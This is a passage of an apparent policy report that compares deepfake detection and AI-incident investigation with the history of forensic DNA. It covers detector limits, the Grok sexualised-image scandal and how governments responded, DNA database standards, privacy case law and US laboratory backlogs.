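Ordinary sharing erases the traces that detectors look for. Social media platforms and messaging apps compress and re-encode files on upload, and a file may pass through several platforms before anyone examines it. Screenshots and re-recordings do more damage. One clip that the Force received, of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran, was a recording of security-camera footage playing on a monitor. Even small changes can reverse a detector's result. anlen and Wojciak describe an AI-generated image that a detector first labelled fake, then authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution.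 In audio, music and overlapping voices can hide the traces, and a detector can misclassify an entire recording if it mixes real and cloned voices.

Gaps in deepfake detectors' training data hurt some countries more than others. In Cambodia, a lower-middle-income country, a leaked clip allegedly caught a former prime minister ordering an assassination, but some tools could not analyze it because they did not support Khmer. Experts found that the datasets behind popular detectors contained mostly white faces, and detectors were more likely to label footage of people who weren't white as fake. Detection results for a video of a Ghanaian politician were uncertain, partly because of his darker skin and partly because of compression. Many detectors analyze only faces, so they are ineffective on footage of explosions or fires, which is a large part of what people share during a war.

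Developers have to keep retraining detectors as new generators appear. Roca and colleagues found that generators leave subtle traces that differ from one model to the next. Some detectors can recognise the output of generators they weren't trained on, but consistently good results depend partly on training with many different generators. Wojciak and anlen saw a sharp rise in suspected AI videos in 2025 after Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2, which produce longer and more coherent scenes. The Force received fewer images that year, but two cases showed how hard it is to detect a change when someone has replaced only a small part of an image.

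The comparison with DNA is weak here. Human DNA stays the same, so a laboratory that validates a method for reading DNA profiles can rely on that validation for years. Testers can validate a deepfake detector only against generators that already exist, and nobody can predict how long the validation will hold.

### What accuracy tests measure

The MNW benchmark, which Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS published in July 2025, shows what a broad test of detectors requires. Roca and colleagues made 250 audio clips with each of 40 speech-generation methods. They then made three altered versions of every clip, by adding artificial noise, adding background sound and stretching the recording, which brought the total to 40,000 files. They also included 250 images from each of 43 generators, ten videos from each of 27, and images altered to fool detectors. They preferred covering more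 generators to collecting more samples from each, because a detector that does well on one generator may fail on another.

The paper describes the test but does not score particular detectors, and the test has limits that would matter to a government. Nearly all the files are synthetic, so the test can measure how often a detector misses a fake but is of little use for measuring false alarms like the one in Georgia. It does include real cases from the Force, some of them judged authentic, but their labels are expert opinions and may be wrong. The sentences in the audio clips come from VCTK, a standard collection of English speech, so a good score would not show that a detector can handle Khmer or Sudanese Arabic.

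Roca and colleagues also advise against using their files to evaluate commercial detectors, because they cannot stop developers from training on the files. Forensic laboratories have the same concern about proficiency tests, which work only if the people taking them do not know the answers. To test a detector, a government would need its own unpublished files of known origin, in its own languages and sent through the apps its citizens use.

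According to anlen and Wojciak, both open-source and commercial detectors performed poorly on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test made up of deepfakes that had circulated online. The open-source models improved significantly after further training on a varied sample of such files, so some of the weakness can be fixed if someone collects the right examples.

The Force's 36% is the closest thing to a result from the field, but it measures only how often the tools gave no reliable answer. A court would need to know how often a confident answer was wrong, with false alarms and misses counted separately. The Force cannot easily calculate that error rate, because in most real cases nobody knows for certain how the file was made.

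WITNESS wants buyers and developers to look beyond accuracy. Its standard has six criteria:

1. performance on the compressed, noisy and unfamiliar files that people actually share;
2. results that a user can understand, with the evidence for them and the tool's limits;
3. access for the intended users, including the cost, the skills required and use without a stable internet connection;
4. fairness across languages, regions and groups of people;
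5. durability, through regular testing and updates, and a plan for withdrawing the tool when updates stop;
6. a place in a wider investigation, alongside other methods.

The criteria are mostly questions, with no pass mark. An official could use them to reject an unsuitable product, but would still need measured error rates before presenting its results in court.

### From a synthetic file to the person who made it

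A correct finding that a file is synthetic answers only part of an investigator's question. Generators leave different traces, so an expert may sometimes be able to narrow down which one produced the file. However, the traces do not identify who used the generator or who first published the result.

A finding that a recording shows no traces of AI can also mislead, because a human impersonator would leave none. Fact-checkers in Georgia asked the Force about a leaked phone call in which a senior cleric seemed to withdraw his support for protests. They asked both whether the audio was AI-generated and whether the cleric was the one speaking. Experts can answer the second question by comparing the recording with authentic samples of the supposed speaker's voice. In a Bolivian case, one team also cloned a businessman's voice to compare the clone with the suspect recording. Such methods require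 advanced skills and plenty of genuine recorded speech, which may not exist for a local journalist or a private citizen.

WITNESS does not expect detection tools to identify culprits. anlen and Wojciak say that a tool's results should leave out information about who created and shared the content, to protect those people's privacy. That is reasonable for a service to journalists, but police need that information. The platform and the company behind the generator are most likely to have it, in their records of accounts and prompts. In July 2026 the AI company xAI sued a man who had used its chatbot Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026), and nobody could have identified him from the images alone.

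### The Grok images: a known generator and missing records

Grok was by then at the centre of an international dispute. In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request and post the result. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes millions of sexualised images, mainly of women and girls. At least 23,000 showed child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

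Users' requests to Grok and the resulting images appeared in public on X, so anyone could see which tool had made them, and regulators did not need a deepfake detector. Reuters counted 102 attempts to alter photos in ten minutes on 2 January, according to an article in the library of Indonesia's parliament, the DPR (2026). Once an image left X, it was harder to tell which tool had made it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child sexual abuse material, found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that users of a dark-web forum had shared, but it could say only that the images appeared to come from Grok.

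Indonesia, an upper-middle-income country, acted on what it could observe of Grok from outside. On 7 January its communications ministry announced initial findings that Grok lacked explicit safeguards against making pornographic content from photos of real people (Indonesian National Police, *Communication Ministry Probes Alleged Misuse of Grok AI for Obscene Content*, 2026). A research brief from the DPR attributes the finding to the ministry's monitoring. From this black-box evidence, the ministry could tell that the safeguards were inadequate, but not why, how many Indonesians were victims or who had made the images. Wahyudi Djafar, a policy expert quoted in another article held by the DPR, thought the hardest question was who bore most responsibility under Indonesian law: Grok, X or the user who typed the request.

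The Indonesian ministry blocked Grok on 10 January and summoned X three days later. X promised that nobody would be able to use Grok to generate pornographic content, then sent a letter setting out stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter enforcement and incident response procedures. The ministry restored access conditionally and said it would keep checking whether the measures worked, according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

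Malaysia is also an upper-middle-income country. Its regulator first sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that X's replies relied mainly on users to report abusive images, and that the regulator found they did not address the risks in the tool's design. The regulator blocked Grok on 11 January and lifted the block on 23 January, after X confirmed new safeguards. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, without specifying what these would involve.

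India, a lower-middle-income country with a very large market, made demands of X without imposing a block. On 2 January its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene content, according to The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*. The ministry also ordered a technical and governance review of Grok. X risked losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts if it failed to comply (Storyboard18, 2026). The ministry found X's first reply inadequate and asked for more detail. By 11 January X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, according to government sources in a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026).

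The Indian notice also told X to act without "vitiating the evidence". This matters because removing an illegal image protects the victim but may destroy evidence linking it to an account. India had to trust X to keep copies of what it took down.

All three governments got commitments or removals within a few weeks, which is more than journalists got. When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it received an automated reply that said "Legacy Media Lies" (Ng and Tarigan, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*, 2026). But none of the three governments reported obtaining the logs, a full count of victims or an explanation of how the safeguards had failed. A block pressures a company to change its product, and the company can do so without disclosing what happened.

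Richer governments with stronger legal powers took longer and had mixed results. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had violated the country's privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle points out that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it had produced, as EU law requires, on the risks of its service. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. That fact, one of the more revealing about the cause, came from internal documents that reached the press.

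Regulators can check some of a company's promises without seeing its records. They can repeat the requests that produced abusive results, using harmless test images, and search for material that is still public. Such checks would have been worthwhile after xAI made its pledges. Months later, in June 2026, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

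Outside checks are less useful when the evidence is in private conversations with a model. In November 2026 Malaysia's regulator asked Anthropic for details of a reported effort to influence voters. The regulator will review the company's information before deciding whether to take legal action, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026).

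## How DNA laboratories spread from Britain and the United States

In about 35 years, DNA profiling spread from one university laboratory to police forces in at least 89 countries. Britain and the United States worked out most of the rules for using it, and many other countries adopted similar rules along with American software. Laws on whose DNA the police could keep often came years after the laboratories.

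### The first cases and the challenge in *Castro*

In 1985 Alec Jeffreys and colleagues at the University of Leicester published a way to tell people apart by stretches of DNA that vary greatly from person to person. Williams's *Making Forensic DNA Databases* dates its first use in a criminal investigation to 1987, when English police were looking into the murders of two girls, Lynda Mann and Dawn Ashworth. The test cleared a teenager who had confessed to one of the murders. The murderer, Colin Pitchfork, avoided a mass screening of local men by persuading a colleague to give blood in his name, and police caught him only after the colleague talked about it.

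Several American biotechnology companies saw a market for the technique. The first US trial with DNA evidence, that of Tommy Lee Andrews, also took place in 1987. For about two years, defence lawyers rarely challenged such evidence seriously.

That changed in 1989 with *People v. Castro*, a New York murder case. The company Lifecodes had reported that blood on José Castro's watch matched one of the victims. In a pretrial hearing of about twelve weeks, defence experts showed that the company had declared a match between results that differed by more than its own rules allowed. Experts from both sides then met without the lawyers and agreed that the data were too poor to support a conclusion. The judge accepted DNA profiling in principle but excluded the match because the laboratory had not followed sound procedures. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was the victim's,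 so the match was probably correct even though Lifecodes' data had not established it.

The judge considered whether the method was sound separately from whether the laboratory had used it competently. A court could do the same with AI evidence, but only if the other side can examine the raw data, as Castro's experts did.

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed DNA evidence twice. In its 1992 report, it called for accreditation and regular proficiency tests, and tried to settle a dispute over statistics. Laboratories calculated how rare a profile was by multiplying the frequencies of its separate parts. But people of similar ancestry share more of these parts than they would by chance, so this method could make a profile look rarer than it was. The Council's committee proposed a deliberately cautious rule that limited how rare a laboratory could call a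 profile.

By 1996 better population data were available, and a second committee replaced that rule with formulas that corrected for shared ancestry. Lasting agreement on how to state the strength of a match came 11 years after Jeffreys's paper. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* (Laurent, Burgers and colleagues, 2026) still used one of the 1996 formulas thirty years later.

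### Agreed places in the DNA

Even when courts accepted a laboratory's method, other laboratories could not always use its results, because two profiles can be compared only if they cover the same places in the DNA, known as loci. Modern profiling counts short tandem repeats, which are short sequences repeated several times in a row, at each locus. The counts vary from person to person, and together they form a profile that a computer can store and search as a list of numbers.

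*Beyond the Core* (Ramos, Ferreira-Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains how scientists chose the standard loci. The number of repeats at each locus had to vary widely between people. Each locus had to be inherited independently of the others, so that laboratories could multiply the frequencies, and the loci had to work together in one test. Most lie in parts of the DNA that do not code for proteins, which limits what a profile reveals about a person's health or appearance.

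Britain opened the first national DNA database in April 1995, using six loci and a marker for sex. The FBI chose 13 loci for the United States in 1998, and by 1999 Europe had a standard set of seven, all of which were among the American 13. Europe expanded its set to 12 in 2010 and the United States to 20 in 2017. Commercial test kits now cover both sets, so a laboratory that buys one can compare its results with those of most other laboratories.

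The sets of loci had to grow because the databases were growing. Suppose that one unrelated person in 15 matches a crime-scene sample at any given locus. About one person in 11 million (15 to the power of six) would then match at all six loci. A coincidental match is very unlikely when the sample is compared with a single suspect, but a search through a database of a million people has a roughly 9% chance of producing one. With 13 loci, only about one person in two quadrillion would match, so coincidental matches between unrelated people would almost disappear.

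Laurent and colleagues, two of whom work in INTERPOL's DNA unit, used real population data to simulate the risk of false matches in DNA database searches. A single search on six loci had about a 1% risk of at least one false match in a database of 100,000 profiles, 11% in one of a million, and 69% in one of 10 million. With a seventh locus, the risk in the database of 10 million fell to about 6%. INTERPOL and the EU still require at least six matching loci before they report a hit. Since 2016 the United States has accepted profiles with as few as eight loci, provided that no more than one unrelated person in 10 million would be expected to share them.

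AI forensics has no agreed equivalent of these loci. Model version attestation, the dated record of exactly which model was running, would provide part of one, because two investigators could check whether they were dealing with the same version. However, investigators would learn less from a match than they do with DNA, because a full DNA profile identifies one person, or identical twins, while millions of people may use the same version of a model on the same day. They would still need account records to identify the person responsible.

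### Shared software and the price of access

The FBI's software for storing and comparing DNA profiles, the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS), began in 1990 as a pilot in 14 state and local laboratories, according to the FBI's *CODIS* leaflet. The DNA Identification Act of 1994 authorized the FBI to run a national index, which links laboratory and state databases.

The same Act required a panel of outside experts, which first met in 1995, according to the FBI. One of its early tasks was to write quality standards for DNA laboratories. A laboratory must meet such standards before it can contribute profiles to the national index. Laboratories have a practical reason to comply, since those outside the index cannot compare their evidence with other laboratories' profiles.

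Britain imposed a similar condition on private companies. The Police Foundation (2017) reports that only six companies could supply profiles to the national database, and each needed accreditation from both the national accreditation service and the database's custodian. INTERPOL's *Best Practice Principles* (2015) recommends that any country building a database require accreditation for taking part.

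This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI incidents at present. The main catalogues of incidents are public, so nobody can withhold access from an investigator who does poor work. A restricted archive of logs and full case files might be valuable enough that investigators would accept quality checks to use it.

### How many countries have databases

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has counted databases several times, but its figures are difficult to compare.

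| Count | Countries using DNA profiling | Countries with a national database |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Not given | 43 |
| 2008 survey, as reported by others | 120 | 54 |
| 2016 survey, as reported by others | Not given | 69 |
| 2019 survey, combined with 2016 replies | 89 | 70 |

The 2006 figure comes from INTERPOL (2006), which had 184 member countries at the time and counted another 11 databases in development. The apparent fall from 120 countries to 89 almost certainly reflects incomplete data rather than a real decline. For INTERPOL's *Global DNA Profiling Survey Results 2019* (2019), 110 of 194 members replied. INTERPOL added 20 replies from the previous survey and left out anything a country had not agreed to publish. China's entry is blank, for example, although GDO's *DNA profiles in G20 and EU countries* puts the number of profiles there at about 80 million in 2021.

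Seventy is therefore a minimum. It also appears to be the newest count, because Laurent and colleagues still relied on it in April 2026. Ninety-eight sites in 57 countries outside the United States use CODIS, the American system, according to an undated ISHI News article, *CODIS and NDIS Update*. In 2006 INTERPOL counted 24 countries using it.

Forty of the 70 databases were in Europe and seven were in Africa (Algeria, Botswana, Egypt, Morocco, South Africa, Sudan and Tunisia). Of these seven countries, only Sudan is now low-income. South Africa held 98% of the profiles that African countries disclosed. Four more African countries used DNA profiling without a database, and one of them, Ghana, reported fewer than 1,200 profiles. Most African members did not reply, so the survey probably missed some laboratories, but the gap between the regions is too large for missing replies to explain fully.

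Countries can also search each other's profiles. INTERPOL set up its own database in 2002, which now holds more than 280,000 profiles from 87 countries, according to INTERPOL's *DNA* page. EU countries can search one another's national databases directly under rules named after the German town of Prüm. The search initially shows only whether there is a match, and the searching country must make a further request for the person's identity. *Trends in forensic DNA database* (Amankwaa, 2019) cites a British government estimate from 2015 that an exchange took about 15 minutes through Prüm and 143 days through INTERPOL. INTERPOL now returns search results within minutes, though the search is only the first part of an exchange.

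### Brazil: from six laboratories to a network

Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, is an example of how DNA laboratories developed outside rich countries. The police of the Federal District, which includes the capital, began work on forensic genetics in 1992 and first used it in a case in 1994, according to Jordão, Ribeiro and Santos (2025). In the early 2000s the country had only six forensic genetics laboratories. They could compare a sample from a crime with one from a known suspect, but they did not exchange DNA profiles, so they could not link crimes in different states.

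Ronaldo Carneiro da Silva Junior, the administrator of the national database, described what followed in an interview with Bingham in *Advancing Forensic Science in Latin America*. In 2002 a national security plan approved the idea of DNA databases, and the government began investing in training, laboratories and legislation. Scientists and forensic experts held the first meeting of a national network in 2007. In 2009 the Federal Police signed an agreement with the FBI to use CODIS, and installation and training followed in 2010. Lago (2024) adds that the experts who took the training came from state forensic units that had DNA laboratories or were about to open them.

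At first, Brazil's databases could hold only profiles from crime scenes and missing-person cases. Investigators could link two crimes to the same unknown person but could not search for that person among convicted offenders. In 2012 Congress passed a law allowing convicted offenders' profiles to be added, and a decree formally created the network and the national database in 2013. By about 2020, laboratories in 18 states, the Federal District and the Federal Police were contributing profiles, and the remaining eight states were preparing to join. Brazil also tied access to laboratory quality. Acre, one of the eight, was admitted after the network's committee had reviewed an audit of its laboratory.

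A country could have a network of laboratories and still lack a useful database. At the end of 2018 Brazil held only 18,064 profiles, according to INTERPOL's survey, while Canada, with less than a fifth of the population, held 535,236. Brazil had begun collecting samples from convicted offenders in prisons that year. The number of profiles from known people eventually grew almost 28-fold, and the number of matches nearly fourfold. Matches grew more slowly, presumably because each one also needs a profile from a crime scene, which prison sampling does not provide.

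The official who ran the database gave these figures in an interview published by Promega, a company that sells DNA testing kits. They show that the network was active, but not how many matches led to a conviction.

### What free software saved, and what it left to pay for

Because Brazil uses CODIS, it did not have to develop or buy a matching system. According to the FBI's *Capabilities of CODIS Software*, public laboratories get the software, upgrades and technical support free but pay for their own computers and supporting software. The copies given to foreign countries are not connected to the American network, so Brazil's profiles stay in Brazil and its laboratories do not need the FBI's permission for each search.

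Brazil depends on the FBI for upgrades and support. If the agreement ended, Brazil's existing copies of the software would probably keep working for a while, but they would become harder to maintain, and moving a national network to another system would be expensive. Brazil has reduced the risk somewhat by building its own expertise. The Federal Police linked the database to Inteligeo, a mapping system they had developed, so investigators could see where crimes with matching DNA had taken place.

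The software is also a small part of the cost of a laboratory. A donor can give it away at almost no extra cost, but somebody has to keep paying for the chemicals used in each test and for maintaining the instruments. Carneiro da Silva Junior named economic difficulties, outdated equipment and slow legislation among the main problems for Latin American laboratories.

Whether a tool runs on the investigator's own computers matters a great deal in AI investigations. The outside team in the Hugging Face case analyzed the evidence with OpenAI's models, using free credits and under usage limits that OpenAI controlled. A state that relied on such a hosted service would depend on it more than Brazil depends on CODIS, because the provider could end access at any time and might itself be under investigation.

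### What databases did to crime

Supporters often measure a database's success by its hits. ISHI News credits CODIS with aiding more than 400,000 investigations. That figure shows that police use the system, but they might have solved some of those cases without it. To find out whether databases reduce crime, researchers need to compare offenders whose DNA was on file with similar offenders whose DNA was not.

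The economist Jennifer Doleac did this for the United States in a 2017 paper, *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*. States expanded their databases at different times, adding new categories of offender from a fixed date. Doleac compared people released from prison shortly before such a date with those released shortly after, who were much more likely to have a profile on file but were otherwise similar. Having a profile on file reduced the chance of another conviction within five years by 17% for serious violent offenders and 6% for serious property offenders. A database also makes reoffenders easier to catch, which should raise convictions, so the true fall in offending was probably larger. Doleac also found that larger databases reduced states' overall crime rates, at a lower cost than longer sentences or more police.

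Anker, Doleac and Landersø found a larger effect in Denmark, in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021). In 2005 Denmark began to register the DNA of nearly everyone charged with an offence that could lead to at least 18 months in prison, which raised the share of charged people who entered the database from about 4% to about 40%. The researchers compared people charged just before and just after the change, and found that registration reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42%. Registration also made repeat offenders easier to identify, which allowed the researchers to estimate that a 1% increase in the risk of detection cut crime by more than 2%.

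These study designs are strong because the date of a legal change has little to do with an individual's character. But both countries are rich and already had working laboratories. Deterrence depends on the risk of being caught, which is lower if police do not collect samples or a laboratory takes years to test them. A poorer country with a long backlog should not expect to match Denmark's results by buying the same equipment.

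The benefit may not carry over to AI either. A database deters because an offender's DNA stays the same and could identify them if they offend again. An AI developer can replace its model after an incident, and a record of the old version would not help identify the new one. A company or user might still behave more carefully if they expected investigators to trace harm to them, but nobody has measured this as Doleac and her co-authors did for DNA.

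### The objection that databases spread without safeguards

A larger DNA database helps police catch more people partly because it holds more profiles, including those of some people who have done nothing wrong. In *Forensic Genetics*, an essay for the Open Society Foundations, Gruber argues that governments expanded DNA databases with little public debate and then exported them to countries with a questionable rule of law. A 1992 report on New York's plans said the state's database would include only murderers and sex offenders. By the time Gruber wrote, American states were collecting DNA from much wider groups, and some kept profiles of people who had been arrested but never convicted. African Americans were 12% of the US population but 40% of the people in the federal database. Gruber counted 56 countries with databases and judged that none had sufficient safeguards for privacy and human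 rights.

Britain had gone further than most countries. From 2001, police could indefinitely keep the DNA of anyone arrested for a recordable offence, a broad category that includes many minor crimes. Two people challenged this. One, known as S, was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court later acquitted him. Prosecutors had dropped the case against the other, Michael Marper. On 4 December 2008, in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that keeping their fingerprints and DNA violated their right to private life. It objected that the policy applied regardless of the suspect's age or the seriousness of the offence.

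Hindmarsh and Prainsack (2012), in *Key issues in DNA profiling and databasing*, call the judgment "a major blow" to the British database. Parliament changed the law in 2012. According to Amankwaa, police must now delete the profiles of unconvicted people when a case ends or, for some offences, after two or three years. Within six months, they must also destroy the original sample, which contains far more information than the profile. Even with these limits, the database still held the profiles of over six million people in 2018.

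The judgment influenced opinion in other countries. *Forensic DNA databases*, a review covering more than 100 countries, found growing agreement that governments should destroy samples and delete innocent people's profiles. But practice often lagged behind. Hurst (2011) observed in *Forensic DNA Policy Developments* that most countries had begun testing crime-scene evidence, while many were only starting to consider laws on whose profiles to keep. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, opened its database in 1997 but did not pass a law to regulate it until 2013, according to Le Roux-Kemp in *Forensic DNA Databases in Hong Kong and China*. Kuwait, a high-income country, passed a law in 2015 to collect everyone's DNA, but its Constitutional Court later struck the law down.

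Supporters answer that a country can have both a database and proper limits. INTERPOL's 2015 principles recommend a clear legal basis, rules on whose profiles are added and when they are removed, oversight, and public accountability. Britain has a statutory strategy board and a commissioner who reviews how police use biometric data. This is reasonable, but the limits need continuous enforcement. Amankwaa reports that the commissioner found cases in which Britain had sent personal details abroad with a profile before anyone had confirmed a match. Some searches had also gone ahead without the board's approval. The authorities took steps to correct these problems because the commissioner had the power to look for them.

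Brazil's network of DNA databases, the RIBPG, had to defend the compulsory sampling of serious offenders before the Supreme Court (RIBPG, 2025). Governments that import the technology may never face such a challenge if their countries lack an independent court or regulator.

The same objection applies to the logs that AI investigators need. Keeping everyone's prompts in case a user or model later causes harm is like keeping everyone's DNA in case someone later commits a crime, and prompts can reveal much more than a DNA profile. The reasoning in *S. and Marper* suggests that a law requiring AI companies to keep such logs would need time limits, different rules for different levels of risk, and controls on who may search them.

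People in poorer countries may want DNA technology and still worry about who controls it. Smith and Horne (2024), in *Establishing forensic DNA databases in Africa*, discuss a survey of 470 people in Burkina Faso, a low-income country that was planning a database. Nearly 92% supported using DNA technology in criminal justice, but there were concerns about how the authorities would manage and secure the database.

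## American DNA backlogs: why more money did not end the queue

Many countries borrowed their DNA software and standards from the United States, but American laboratories have struggled to keep up with demand. Since 2004 the federal government has given states and cities money to reduce their backlogs. State and local laboratories completed more requests every year from 2011 to 2017, yet their combined backlog almost doubled.

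### The arithmetic of a queue

A backlog changes by the difference between the work that comes in and the work that goes out:

**Backlog at end of year = backlog at start + requests received − requests completed**

Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 100 unfinished requests, receives 1,050 and completes 1,000. It completes 95% as many requests as it receives, but its backlog grows by half, to 150.

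A laboratory that keeps up on average can still be slow, because requests arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one team handles requests one at a time, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. The average time from receipt to report is then:

**W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

Here μ is the number of requests the team could complete in a week if it were always busy, and λ is the number that arrive in an average week. For a team that could complete ten a week, the formula gives these waits:

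| Requests arriving per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a report |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a week |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks |

If ten or more requests arrive each week, the queue grows without limit. Real laboratories work on many requests at once, so their waits would differ, but would still rise steeply near full capacity. Leaving analysts free a fifth of the time keeps the wait short, though a funder might regard that time as a waste of money. The same arithmetic applies to backlogs in southern Africa, to queues of seized phones, and to any future office that investigates AI incidents.

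### What counts as a backlog

The national backlog figures use a 30-day limit set by NIJ, the Justice Department's research agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the figures in 2019. According to its report, *DNA Evidence*, the 30 days begin when evidence reaches the part of the laboratory that analyzes DNA. A gun that spends two months in the fingerprint section first is not counted in the DNA backlog during that time. Laboratories also differ on whether screening an item for blood and then testing its DNA counts as one request or two.

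Average turnaround times can mislead too, because they cover only finished cases. A laboratory that completes its oldest cases will report a longer average for a while, even though its service is improving.

The largest omission from the official backlog is evidence that police never sent to a laboratory. NIJ calls this evidence "unsubmitted." Much of the public concern is about sexual assault kits, which hold swabs and other samples that medical staff collect from a victim's body. Nobody knows how many unsubmitted kits there are nationwide, but by June 2018 the recipients of one federal grant had found 102,837. When police send these kits to a laboratory, the official backlog may rise even though no more victims are waiting than before.

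Counts of AI incidents would have the same problem. If a law required companies to report incidents they had previously kept to themselves, a regulator would have more open cases even if AI systems had become no more dangerous.

### What the Debbie Smith Act paid for

The Debbie Smith Act of 2004, named after a rape survivor, authorised federal grants for DNA testing. The main grant programme is now called DNA Capacity Enhancement for Backlog Reduction. By 2019 it and its predecessors had awarded nearly $1 billion. GAO had published yearly figures in 2018, which show how a modest gap between arrivals and completions built up:

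| | 2011 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 241,575 | 290,564 | +20% |
| Requests completed | 216,946 | 254,004 | +17% |
| Backlog at end of year | 91,323 | 161,862 | +77% |

The backlog reached about 169,000 requests at the end of 2017. Laboratories closed some requests without analysis, for example because a suspect had pleaded guilty, and the backlog would otherwise have grown faster.

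The backlog would probably have been larger without the grants. Yearly grants fell from $88.7 million in 2011 to $61.1 million in 2017, while the backlog was growing, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *DNA Capacity Enhancement for Backlog Reduction Program* (2023). They recovered to $100 million in 2022, but that was still small compared with publicly funded crime laboratories' combined budget of roughly $2 billion in 2020.

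The Bureau, which now runs the programme, credits it with 1,482,603 completed cases and 295,107 database matches by May 2023. But Senator John Cornyn's office, which promotes the Act, has given a total of more than 860,000 cases since 2004, and neither office explains how it counted.

GAO criticised how the Justice Department judged the programme. The department used six performance measures, including cases analyzed and database matches, but none tracked the backlog and five had no numerical target. NIJ officials told GAO that eliminating the backlog was not achievable in the foreseeable future because they did not control demand.

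The newest federal census of laboratories, *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023), reports a 2020 backlog of 126,100 requests for DNA and related biological analysis of crime evidence, up from 107,800 in 2014 and 103,500 in 2009. The 2020 figure is not comparable with GAO's 169,000, partly because the census leaves out requests that laboratories sent elsewhere. Some laboratories had also suspended work during the COVID-19 pandemic.

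The backlog of samples from convicted offenders and people under arrest did fall sharply, from 502,500 in 2009 to 64,800 in 2014. These samples are quick and cheap to test because each contains one person's DNA, whereas crime-scene evidence may be degraded or contain several people's DNA. Officials told GAO that federal money had given laboratories enough capacity to deal with them. Laboratories also received about a third fewer of these samples in 2020 than in 2009. Money worked best where the task was uniform and demand was not rising, but even this backlog had risen again to 121,000 by the end of 2020.

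AI incidents will probably resemble crime-scene evidence more than offender samples, since each may involve a different product, set of logs and possible cause. But many complaints may concern the same version of the same model, so one investigation could sometimes resolve hundreds of them.

### Why faster laboratories received more work

Early results from Project FORESIGHT, a West Virginia University study of laboratory efficiency cited by GAO, suggest that police send a laboratory more evidence when it gets faster. Detectives who expect a result in a month will request tests they would skip if the wait were a year. Some of the extra capacity therefore goes to more tests rather than shorter waits. Those tests may solve crimes, so the money was not necessarily wasted.

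More sensitive methods added to the demand for testing. Analysts can now obtain a profile from the few cells left when someone touches an object, so many more items are worth testing. Police also reopened cases from before DNA profiling. As the national database grew, a crime-scene profile became more likely to match someone, which gave police another reason to submit evidence.

Legislators added to the demand for testing. By September 2018 at least 27 states required police to submit sexual assault kits for testing, and 23 of them had passed their laws since 2014. Eleven also required police to submit old kits. Stateline's *Forensic crime labs are buckling as new technology increases demand* (2025) reports that some states expanded mandatory testing without providing extra money.

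Laboratories could not expand at the same speed. New analysts need months or years of training, and experienced ones often leave for better pay at private or federal laboratories. At the end of 2020, public crime laboratories had about 1,500 vacancies and 15,600 full-time-equivalent staff. The average turnaround for DNA requests stayed around 150 days from 2011 to 2017, although many laboratories did not report it. Trends varied widely among grant recipients, and 22 of the 82 with complete data reduced their backlogs over the period.

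### Cleveland: from stored kits to convictions

In 2009 police in Cleveland, Ohio, found the remains of 11 women in the home of the serial killer Anthony Sowell. The investigation revealed that officers had not followed up earlier reports that might have led them to him. The city began reviewing how it handled sexual assaults, and an inventory found thousands of rape kits from 1993 to 2009 that police had never submitted for testing. In 2013 the prosecutor for Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, set up a task force to have every kit tested and investigate the results.

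Lovell and Flannery (2017), in *Describing and Quantifying How Previously Unsubmitted SAKs Advance from Testing to Disposition*, followed the kits through each stage. By September 2016 the totals were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Kits tested | 4,966 |
| Kits that gave a DNA profile suitable for the database | 2,934 |
| Kits with a database match | 1,935 |
| Investigations opened | 6,457 |
| Investigations completed | 2,454 |
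| Investigations that led to an indictment | 623 |
| Cases that ended in a guilty plea or verdict | 214 |

The later rows do not follow directly from the number of kits because the task force opened an investigation for each possible offender and also reviewed older kits that a laboratory had tested less thoroughly.

The laboratory had tested the evidence from the police storeroom, but 4,003 investigations were still open. The task force had 22 investigators, two of them part-time, and each completed about 37 investigations a year. At that rate they would have needed about five more years to finish, even if no new cases had arrived.

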